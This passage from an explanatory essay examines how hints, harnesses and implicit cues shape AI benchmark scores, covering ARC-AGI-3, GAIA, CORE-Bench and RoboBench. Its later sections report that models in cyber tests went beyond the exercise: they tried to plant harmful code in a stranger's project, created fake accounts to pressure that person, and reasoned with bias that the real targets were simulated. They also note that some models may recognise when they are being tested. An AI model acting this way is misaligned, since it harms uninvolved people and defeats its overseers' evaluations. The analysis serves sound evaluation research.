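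The total also doesn't show what kind of help the model needed. A three-bit hint could direct the shop agent to one of eight dashboard panels, which addresses a failure to notice something, or select one of eight possible rules, which addresses a failure of inference. The evaluator therefore has to record each hint's content as well as its size.

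## Reasoning scaffolds and harnesses

A reasoning scaffold states no facts about the task, so it has no content to count in bits. If telling the shop agent to write a plan helps, the agent already had the information but was not using it well. Harness features, by contrast, change what the agent can remember and do by keeping its history, running its code or checking its answers.

| Aid | Kind | If removing it lowers the score, perhaps the agent |
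| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to write a plan first | Reasoning scaffold | Can plan but doesn't unless told to |
| Instruction to review its work every ten commands (reflection) | Reasoning scaffold | Can spot its mistakes but rarely looks for them |
| Instruction to treat the disk, the order and the restart as separate problems (decomposition) | Reasoning scaffold | Can solve each part but muddles them together |
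| Stored record of commands and reasoning | Harness feature | Loses its place |
| Tool for running code | Harness feature | Knows what to calculate but calculates badly |
| Automatic check that orders are moving | Harness feature | Can't tell when it has finished |

The last column uses "perhaps" because most of these aids do more than one thing. A plan also gives the model more text to reason in. The automatic check is partly a hint because it shows whether the current repair works. Decomposition becomes a harness feature when separate calls handle the parts, because the harness then controls what each call receives. In Gringras's safety test, the harness did not pass the answer options to the workers.

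Published comparisons usually change the whole harness at once. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard results for 18 models in various harnesses, but the data were too coarse to separate the effects of tools, memory and prompts.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC grid puzzles, shows how much can depend on one harness feature. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 with 135 small games, which it describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

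The score is higher when the model uses fewer actions. If a fairly efficient person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Later levels have more weight, unfinished levels score zero, and a run stops once the model has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the model completed 40% of the games.

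At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. The prompt told the models that they were playing a game and should win, and that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The paper describes this as using no harness, but software still had to determine what carried over, and that software is a harness in the sense used here.

The paper also reports an early test of a custom harness, in which a team at Duke University let the model run Python code on its record of past frames and actions. With this harness, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that harnesses tuned to known games transfer poorly to new ones and that perceiving the frames does not limit frontier models. One solved game is not enough to support the second conclusion. Code can search a grid for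 objects, so the harness may have removed a perceptual obstacle in the first game, and a different one may have remained in the second.

### What 160 replays could show

ARC Prize then looked for the causes of failure in the models' own words. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it went through 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They named three patterns of failure:

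- The model learned what an action did but not how it served the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key rotated a container and saw by step 6 that another poured paint. It never combined the two to copy the target picture. This was the most common pattern.
- The model mistook the game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.
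- The model finished a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. It took a version of that belief into the second level, which required pushing, and never recovered.

The harness that produced every replay may have contributed to all three apparent reasoning failures. As OpenAI later pointed out, it discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Without that reasoning, a model may reopen a question it had already settled, or keep a wrong conclusion from its notes because it can no longer see how weak the evidence was. ARC Prize found both kinds of behaviour. GPT-5.5 named the right idea and then moved through other theories, while Opus 4.7 committed early to wrong ones.

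The replays can show that a model had a correct idea at step 6 and didn't use it later. Finding out whether it reasoned badly or had lost its earlier reasoning would require running the same model on the same games with its reasoning retained. Some errors are harder to blame on memory. For example, a model could mistake a game for Breakout because of how it looks even if it had its full history.

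The difference between the two models is also less certain than the patterns they shared. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate "analysis mode" that elicited more explicit descriptions. Some of the difference in style may come from that change.

### Two settings and a tripled score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the kind of experiment that had been missing, though on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers saw the model spend a long time on each action and make little progress, and they found two likely causes in the harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. It also used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages, including the record of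 early moves, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This aid has unusually few confounds. It gave the model no information about the games beyond what the model had already seen or worked out. Extra computation, the usual alternative explanation when a scaffold helps, can't account for the gain, because the model wrote far less. But OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

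The tripled score is also easy to misread because the scoring is squared. A model could roughly triple its score by finishing the same levels in about 40% fewer actions. Fewer actions can't be the whole explanation, since in one game GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Even so, the two settings closed only 25 points, or 29%, of the model's 86.7-point gap to a perfect score. Poor reasoning of the kind ARC Prize described may well account for much of the rest. The experiment also does not show how GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 would have done with their reasoning retained. Official scores rose from GPT-5.5's 0.4% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% before OpenAI changed the harness, so that rise must be due mainly to the newer model.

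### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses of its own. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best scores of OpenAI's next major model on non-public games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores used different reasoning-effort settings, and the gap changes considerably when the harnesses are compared at the same setting.

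| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Without the adapter, more effort usually helped a lot, as one would expect if the model had to rebuild its understanding of the game on every turn. The exception was the Standard harness, where the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. The adapter also seems to do more than retain reasoning. In the bottom row, where reasoning was off and there should be little or nothing private to retain, it still raised the score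 by 61.5 points.

At maximum effort, the adapter removed 96% of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall, while a similar aid removed 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The games differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the aid addressed the main obstacle for Astra and a lesser one for Sol. Astra could evidently work out the rules of almost every game, and on the Standard harness it mostly failed to carry that understanding forward well enough. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

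OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, a score obtained with the adapter. A news article by Constantin (2026) was headlined *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Neither the model nor the harness alone explains the score. An earlier model with retained reasoning reached 38.3% on the public games, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without retained reasoning. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% to that 62.7% may not be due to the model alone, because OpenAI describes the July harness as dropping old messages, while ARC Prize describes the September harness as keeping notes throughout a game.

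The gap persisted with the next models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did much better with the adapter than without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness, so the choice of harness also affects which developer appears to be ahead.

### A common harness or a native one

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as fair because every model gets the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores can't come from one company's better engineering. The foundation also believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Its original paper adds that scores from a harness built for the benchmark measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

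OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to reason privately before acting, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and deploys them the same way in its products. A test that discards the reasoning measures the model under conditions that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings used in practice.

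OpenAI has the better case on what the July score meant, because the settings were general and contained nothing about puzzle games, so the foundation's objection to purpose-built harnesses doesn't apply. An identical interface can also handicap some models more than others, since a model that thinks mostly in private loses more when the harness keeps only visible notes. But if each company supplies its own harness, differences in their scores no longer reflect the models alone. ARC Prize now treats these as separate questions, and its testing policy requires each result to be labeled with the harness that produced it.

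### Three scaffolds, five models

The ARC-AGI-3 results cover only one kind of harness feature and a few models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same harness change can help some models and hurt others, and that it substantially reorders the rankings on most benchmarks. A controlled test of that claim needs to run several models with each of several scaffolds, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) does. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of inference. Starace ran 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels three times each, with reasoning modes switched off.

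The first scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model plays three roles: a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% correctly with the three roles and 56% with ReAct. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault at the provider. If those runs count as wrong, the gap falls to 14 points. The fault affected the two structured scaffolds much more often, so 14 is probably too low, but 28 may be too high if the excluded questions were harder than the rest.

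Structured thinking also probably didn't produce the whole gap. The two structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser and no editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the loop and the tools together. The two structured scaffolds, which shared their tools, had nearly the same estimated effect on Opus 4.7, so better tools could explain much of that model's gain.

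One result holds despite this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, scored only 22.6% on the easier questions with a plan written in advance, clearly less than with the three roles and the same tools. An aid that only organises thought can evidently lower a model's score, perhaps because a weak model writes a poor plan and then follows it.

Two of the predictions Starace registered before collecting the data bear on attribution. The first was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, they did not. Excluding faulty runs, the gaps for the three Claude models were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the strongest model had the largest gap. The second prediction was that planning ahead would help most on questions with documents to read. It did so in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that advantage disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty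 runs. The test was weak because only 16 questions came with documents, and two models already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct. Still, the failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about inferring from an aid's design which failure it will fix.

### When the scaffold changes the method

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research from its code. Anthropic's repairs had previously more than doubled a score on the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models in several harnesses on a corrected version with 39 tasks.

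| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The developer's own harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent is the best of the three harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so no single number can describe its effect on both models. Reasoning settings differed between some combinations of model and harness, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent as in its own developer's harness and still scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent.

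Nadgir and colleagues also looked at which tasks each combination solved. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. They take this as a sign that scaffolds alter which tasks a model can solve, but chance could produce the same pattern. Two unrelated sets of results with that score would differ on about 11.5 of the 39 tasks on average.

Their evidence about method is stronger and directly concerns perception. Many of the tasks ask about a figure in a paper, which an agent can answer either by drawing the figure and looking at it or by calculating the answer without looking. GPT-5.4 read a picture in 1% of its runs in its developer's harness and in 56% in CORE-Agent. Answers read from pictures were right 93% of the time when the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and looked at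 a picture instead.

The same model on the same task can therefore fail at perception in one harness and not need perception at all in another. An evaluator who supplied correct descriptions of the figures would attribute a large share of the failures in CORE-Agent to perception, and probably almost none of those in other harnesses. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", since the scaffold limits the available approaches and the model determines how well it can carry them out.

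### What many calls can compute that one cannot

There is also a mathematical reason why a harness can do more than bring out an ability the model already had. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, consider the task of deciding whether a network of points joined by one-way links contains a route from a point s to a point t. In the shop, the points could be states of the system and the links single commands.

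Suppose the model can only answer whether there is a direct link from u to v. A harness can use these answers to determine whether t can be reached from s. It starts at s, queries the model to find the points one link away, and adds them to a list. It then does the same for each point on the list until it finds t or runs out of new points. With N points, this takes at most N² queries, and the harness has to store only which points it has reached.

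The model may instead have to decide in one call, with the whole network in its prompt. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute, a class of problems called TC⁰. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most theorists believe TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer every route-finding question in one pass.

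A short chain of thought doesn't change this. If the chain's length grows only as c·log₂ n, where n is the length of the input, and each step is one of k symbols, there are only about n^(c·log₂ k) possible chains. A circuit of polynomial size can check them all in parallel, so the model still computes nothing outside TC⁰. A much longer chain can exceed this limit because each step can build on the previous result.

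The theorem rests on an unproved conjecture and concerns every possible network as the size grows without bound, so it doesn't establish whether a particular model will fail on a particular graph. Gai and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training "student" models to reproduce the work of a model in a harness. Tiny students the same size as the original fell short on nested brackets and Sokoban, no matter how the researchers varied the training data. Larger students matched the original and then surpassed it. On arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, a model trained to write out at least 19 steps matched the harness's performance without using one.

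The pattern held on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, reached 43.6% with a harness that made 85 calls and combined their solutions. A student of the same size, answering in a single call, levelled off near 36%. Starting the student from a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

### Whose capability a harnessed score measures

In the route-finding example, the model looks up links and the harness does the search, so a high score shows only that the system as a whole can find routes. The Provider Adapter contains no search procedure. It never proposes or rejects a move, and the work it preserves is the model's own. Its effect is closer to that of the longer chain of thought, which let a model do without the harness. That is a good reason to count GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% as the model's own capability, which would not be true of a score achieved with a harness that contained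 a handwritten strategy for solving the game.

Tools are an intermediate case. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it execute code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and board parsers. The model produced the strategy, but the code interpreter carried it out reliably. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of model and tools because the human testers had no interpreter.

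The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. The ARC-AGI-3 paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as an external technique used with GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. It predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will also be built into models. What counts as the model's own capability therefore depends partly on how much of the work the developer has moved behind the interface.

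Evaluators can often choose a harness based on how the score will be used. Gundlach and colleagues advise using the harness that people will use in deployment to predict how a model will perform there, and taking the best of several harnesses to estimate how much it could do. An argument that a model is safe because it is incapable needs the second kind of test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% would have been weak evidence for such an argument, since any developer using OpenAI's interface could have turned on the two settings that nearly tripled its score on the public games.

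## Implicit cues in the task and its surroundings

Besides the hints, scaffolds and harness features that people supply on purpose, a task contains implicit cues. These carry useful information although nobody states them as instructions, like the amber label on the shop's dashboard. Suppose someone has also saved the old logs in a folder called "disk-full outages". An agent that can't read the dashboard could get the diagnosis from the folder's name, restore the shop and be wrongly credited with reading the dashboard.

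The agent's score understates how well it can repair a shop if it misses the label, and overstates how well it reads dashboards if it relies on the folder's name. The evaluator can test for a missed cue by making it explicit, for example by telling the agent that the disk warning matters. If the agent then succeeds, the missed cue was probably the obstacle. To test whether the agent relies on a cue, the evaluator removes it, here by renaming the folder "logs", and checks whether the score falls. Both tests require the evaluator to suspect the cue first, which is harder when the agent relies on it, because those runs succeed and people seldom investigate successful runs.

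### Requests that leave the goal unsaid

People often describe a situation and expect the listener to work out what they want. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models can do this when planning for robots. The model sees a picture of a scene and writes a list of actions. The instruction either states the goal, such as fetching a drink, or only implies it, as when the user mentions being thirsty. The picture and the reference plan are the same in both versions.

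Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the 18 models on explicit instructions, with 79.9 out of 100, but fell to 61.4 on implicit ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 74.6 to 50.8, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 56.0 to 23.9. The human reference scores were nearly the same, at 59.9 on explicit instructions and 61.1 on implicit ones. The comparison with the models is loose because the people judged candidate plans instead of writing their own, but the human scores give no sign that the implicit requests were unclear.

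Luo and colleagues then tried a reasoning scaffold on 100 of the implicit tasks, instructing the model to infer what the user wanted, pick out the relevant objects and work out the desired end state before answering. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task with and without the scaffold.

| Model | Change on 61 planning tasks (points) | Change on 39 yes-or-no tasks (points) |
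| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +1.6 | +5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.1 | +5.1 |

A change of 5.1 points on the yes-or-no tasks is a net difference of two answers. Each model got the same score with and without the scaffold on at least 39 of the 61 planning tasks. Scores changed a lot in both directions with an earlier version of the scaffold, but only because it required a single action on the last line, which cut full plans short and spoiled yes-or-no answers.

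Luo and colleagues conclude that the models are limited in working out what people intend, and that prompting can't fix this. The result does count against the simplest explanation, that the models could infer the goal but didn't try. However, these strong models may already look for the user's intention without being told, in which case the scaffold added nothing. The experiment also doesn't separate failures to infer the goal from failures to see the scene. "I'm thirsty" leads to a plan only if the model finds the drink in the picture, whereas an explicit instruction names it. Giving the model an accurate list of the objects, while leaving the request implicit, would show how much of the drop comes from poor vision.

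### Requirements the agent could have discovered

Sometimes the user states the goal but leaves out conditions that any sensible helper would respect. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 such scenarios built around phone functions. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so they can both listen to a podcast, with one earphone each. The phone is set to stereo, so each person would hear only half of the sound, and the balance is set far to one side. The user mentions neither problem, but the agent can find both in the audio settings and passes only if it fixes them.

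The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of a scenario's requirements, so it came close in many of the scenarios it failed. All the models are now old. The pass rate is low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

They examined 156 partly successful runs, focusing on cases where the agent could have found the missing information. Some agents never looked for it and, for example, acted without checking the calendar for a conflict. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

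An agent that never opens the audio settings makes the mistake of deciding not to look. It can't have misread or overlooked the settings, because it never received the information. Yet giving it a correct list of all the settings might well make the run succeed, and a definition based on oracle observations would then count the failure as perceptual. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, the evaluator could tell the agent to inspect the settings before acting. If that works as well as the list, the agent reads settings well enough and only needs to check them. Extended reasoning did little to help, because an agent that hasn't looked at the settings has little information to reason about. It raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 points each and left those of the other models level or slightly lower.

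The benchmark doesn't include versions of its requests that state the missing conditions. Every scenario was passed by at least one model, so none was impossible, but a particular model may have failed because it couldn't carry out the steps. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter therefore can't say what share of the failures came from missed cues.

### Noticing what matters morally

Tests of moral judgement have often made the relevant cues explicit unintentionally. A typical test story contains little except the moral problem, so the model doesn't have to find it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues (2025) compared six leading models of the time with professional philosophers and with people who had no special training. The models generally did better than the untrained people on typical stories, but several did significantly worse on new stories that mixed the morally relevant facts with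 irrelevant details.

The comparison suggests that some models can weigh a moral consideration when a story points to it but miss it among ordinary, irrelevant details. It isn't a clean ablation, because the two sets of stories also differed in other ways. A paired test would take one of the new stories, delete the irrelevant details and ask the same questions. A second version could keep the details and underline the facts that matter. If underlining helped as much as deleting, the model had failed to notice the facts, but if only deleting helped, the amount of text may have been the problem.

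The same doubt applies to an agent doing ordinary work. It may explain conflicts of interest well when asked, and so score well on a questionnaire, but then file an expense claim without noticing that the approver is also the payee.

### Words that seem redundant

Removing a cue can show that an agent depended on words its designers thought unnecessary. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened instructions for agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread", and "take the cup from the fridge" became "take the cup". Human checkers all had to agree that each short version kept the core task and that an agent could still carry it out without ambiguity. This produced 1,303 pairs of instructions.

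Across six agents, built on or including older models such as GPT-4o, success fell by 19.65% and the rate of empty plans rose by 54.10%, both in relative terms. An agent that succeeded on half the full instructions would succeed on about 40% of the short ones, and one that returned no plan for 10% of the full instructions would return none for about 15% of the short ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents relying on helpful but unnecessary wording instead of understanding the task. They distinguish this from ambiguity, since both versions can be carried out. But the shortened instruction can be clear and still give the agent less information. Without "from the fridge", the agent has to search for the cup or guess where cups are kept. Another of their edits shortens "put the cup back into the fridge" to "put the cup back", so the agent has to remember where the cup came from.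 The drop therefore includes both agents that fail because unnecessary wording is gone and agents that fail because they now have to search or infer.

Comparing types of edit could help show why performance drops. Replacing a verb with a synonym removes almost no information, so a large drop after that edit would be hard to explain except by dependence on wording. A drop only after removing locations would suggest a problem with searching or common sense. Qu and colleagues also report that a light method for keeping the agent focused on the goal and discouraging unstated assumptions improved robustness by a factor of 3.36. The agents were therefore probably already capable of handling many of the short instructions, which is the opposite of what the intent scaffold suggested on RoboBench. The models, tasks and aids all differ, so the two results don't conflict.

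### Questions answered without the picture

The simplest thing to remove from a vision test is the picture. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without the picture, keeping the text the same.

| Part of RoboBench | With images | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning from an explicit instruction | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Planning from an implicit instruction | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| Planning across robots, objects and views (average) | 70.9 | 73.7 |
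| Perception questions | 56.2 | 27.1 |
| Choosing where to grip, move or stand | 46.4 | 25.6 |
| Diagnosing failures | 46.2 | 22.3 |

The text-only results only partly support Luo and colleagues' claim that language alone can't solve the benchmark. Without images, the model scored close to random guessing on the perception questions and on choosing where to grip or move, but it could do much of the planning from text alone. GPT-5.4 planned as well from an explicit instruction without the picture as with it, and slightly better without it on the wider set of planning tasks. An instruction that names the object and the action evidently provides most of the information needed to score well, so a high score on those tasks is weak evidence that the model used the picture.

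The implicit instructions test vision better. The picture added 12 points on them, presumably because the wording no longer named everything. GPT-5.4 still scored 38.5 without the picture. The wording can hint at an object without naming it, since someone who is thirsty probably wants a drink, and a drink usually involves a cup.

A little arithmetic shows how far such cues can inflate a score. Suppose a model can read what it needs from the pictures in 40 of 100 questions, and the wording gives away the answer to half of all the questions, spread evenly. The model gets the 40 by looking and half of the other 60 from the wording, so it scores 70%. An evaluator who treats the test as purely visual overstates its ability by 30 points. Without the pictures it would score 50%. If b is the score without pictures and s the score with them, then

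(s − b) / (1 − b)

gives the share of the blind shortfall that the pictures remove, here (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 40%, which is the correct figure. For GPT-5.4 the same formula gives 40% on the perception questions, 20% on implicit planning and about zero on explicit planning.

The correction works only if the questions whose wording gives away the answer are a fair sample of the rest. If they include all 40 whose pictures the model can read, the model scores 50% with or without the pictures, and the formula gives zero even though the model can read 40% of them. Equal blind and sighted scores therefore show that the test doesn't require vision, but the model may still be able to read some of the pictures.

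Text cues also distort the results of a later ablation. If an evaluator gave GPT-5.4 a perfect description of each scene for the explicit planning tasks, the score would probably barely change, since removing the pictures barely changed it. The evaluator might then conclude that the model sees well and plans imperfectly, even though the experiment could not have detected poor vision. Running the task without its input is an easy check to make before supplying a better version of that input.

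### Cues that a person is real

In some tasks, the most important cue is whether the agent's actions have real consequences. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

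In the worst run, the model tried to get harmful code into a software project owned by someone who had no part in the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

The agent may therefore have misjudged a hidden state, taking a real person for a simulated one, or it may have had enough evidence that the person was real and disregarded it. Clearer signs of what is real would help a model that misjudges, but not one that disregards them. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

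The institute's researchers then made the cue explicit in stages (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from a compaction summary of the run just before the model submitted its code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a second program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

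After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would do harm and fell outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

### Misreading the situation or disregarding it

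Correct information about the target prevented none of the attacks, so none of the failure would count as a perception failure under a definition based on oracle observations. In many hint experiments, an aid may fail because the model never took it in. Here the model answered separate questions correctly from the same summary, which strengthens this conclusion and makes simple misreading a poor explanation of the replays.

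These results don't rule out a failure to notice. A question about harm directs the model to the relevant lines of the summary, but nothing does so while it is working on a hacking problem. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scene with other models, the models wrote about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, the model may have overlooked the harm, much as agents printed the name of a planted solution file and carried on. Asking about harm during the run and then letting the model continue would help distinguish a failure to notice from a knowing-doing gap. A model that stopped had probably failed to connect the fact to its plan, while one that answered correctly and attacked anyway would show a knowing-doing gap.

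Inattention can't explain the runs in which the model did consider the harm. In those runs, it often gave bad reasons for saying that the people or the environment were simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task.

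Errors that all point the same way suggest bias, but a bias need not involve a motive. Almost every hacking exercise is simulated, so a model with long experience of them might expect another simulation and misread the evidence to fit, which would also produce errors in one direction. The model's answers are some evidence of a motive, because it called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, though it had found nothing to justify the change. However, it may just have grown more attached to its first guess.

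Anthropic had the same problem in separate incidents, when a misconfiguration connected its models to the internet during tests. In July, the company said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, it withdrew this explanation as too strong because it had relied on the models' own statements. The company now describes the behavior as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when it could cause harm.

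One of its experiments isolates how the model reads evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Evidently the model could read the signs, but something in the history changed how it interpreted them. The history included a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. An evaluator could delete that statement and leave the pursuit of the task intact to see whether the statement or the pursuit of the task produced the bias.

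The incidents also show why models that behave similarly need separate tests. Clearer signs that the situation was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often, so explicit cues partly corrected its mistake about permission.

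The most plausible reading of Mythos 5's behaviour is that its judgement about what was real was biased and that it cared too little about being wrong. Anthropic found that when the model saw signs that its environment was real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This was correct, but it didn't address whether the step could cause harm, and a model that cared whether the environment was real would have had a reason to find out.

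More than one model shows the pattern, although its strength depends on the question asked. In the institute's replays, six of seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The other three of the six may have misjudged the situation to some extent.

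### When the test is the cue

Newer models behave better in such tests, but they may be relying on a cue that the evaluator would like to remove. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of the attack in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models did so far more often. They may attack less because they have better dispositions, or because they recognise the kind of test in which attacking counts against them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment. As with a vision benchmark whose wording gives away the answers, the remedy is to remove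 the cue and rerun the test. This is harder here because nobody has a list of the features that make an exercise look artificial, and researchers can't use real targets to make it more realistic.

A model can also recognise the simulation without suspecting that its character is being tested. GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage in 32% of runs and correctly stated in 89% that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. Its attacks broke the limits of the exercise, but they don't establish what it would do to someone it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment. This is sensible because a model in an earlier incident called real people simulated, and evaluators who excused every attack accompanied by such a statement would have excused that one too.

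### The dispute over shutdown

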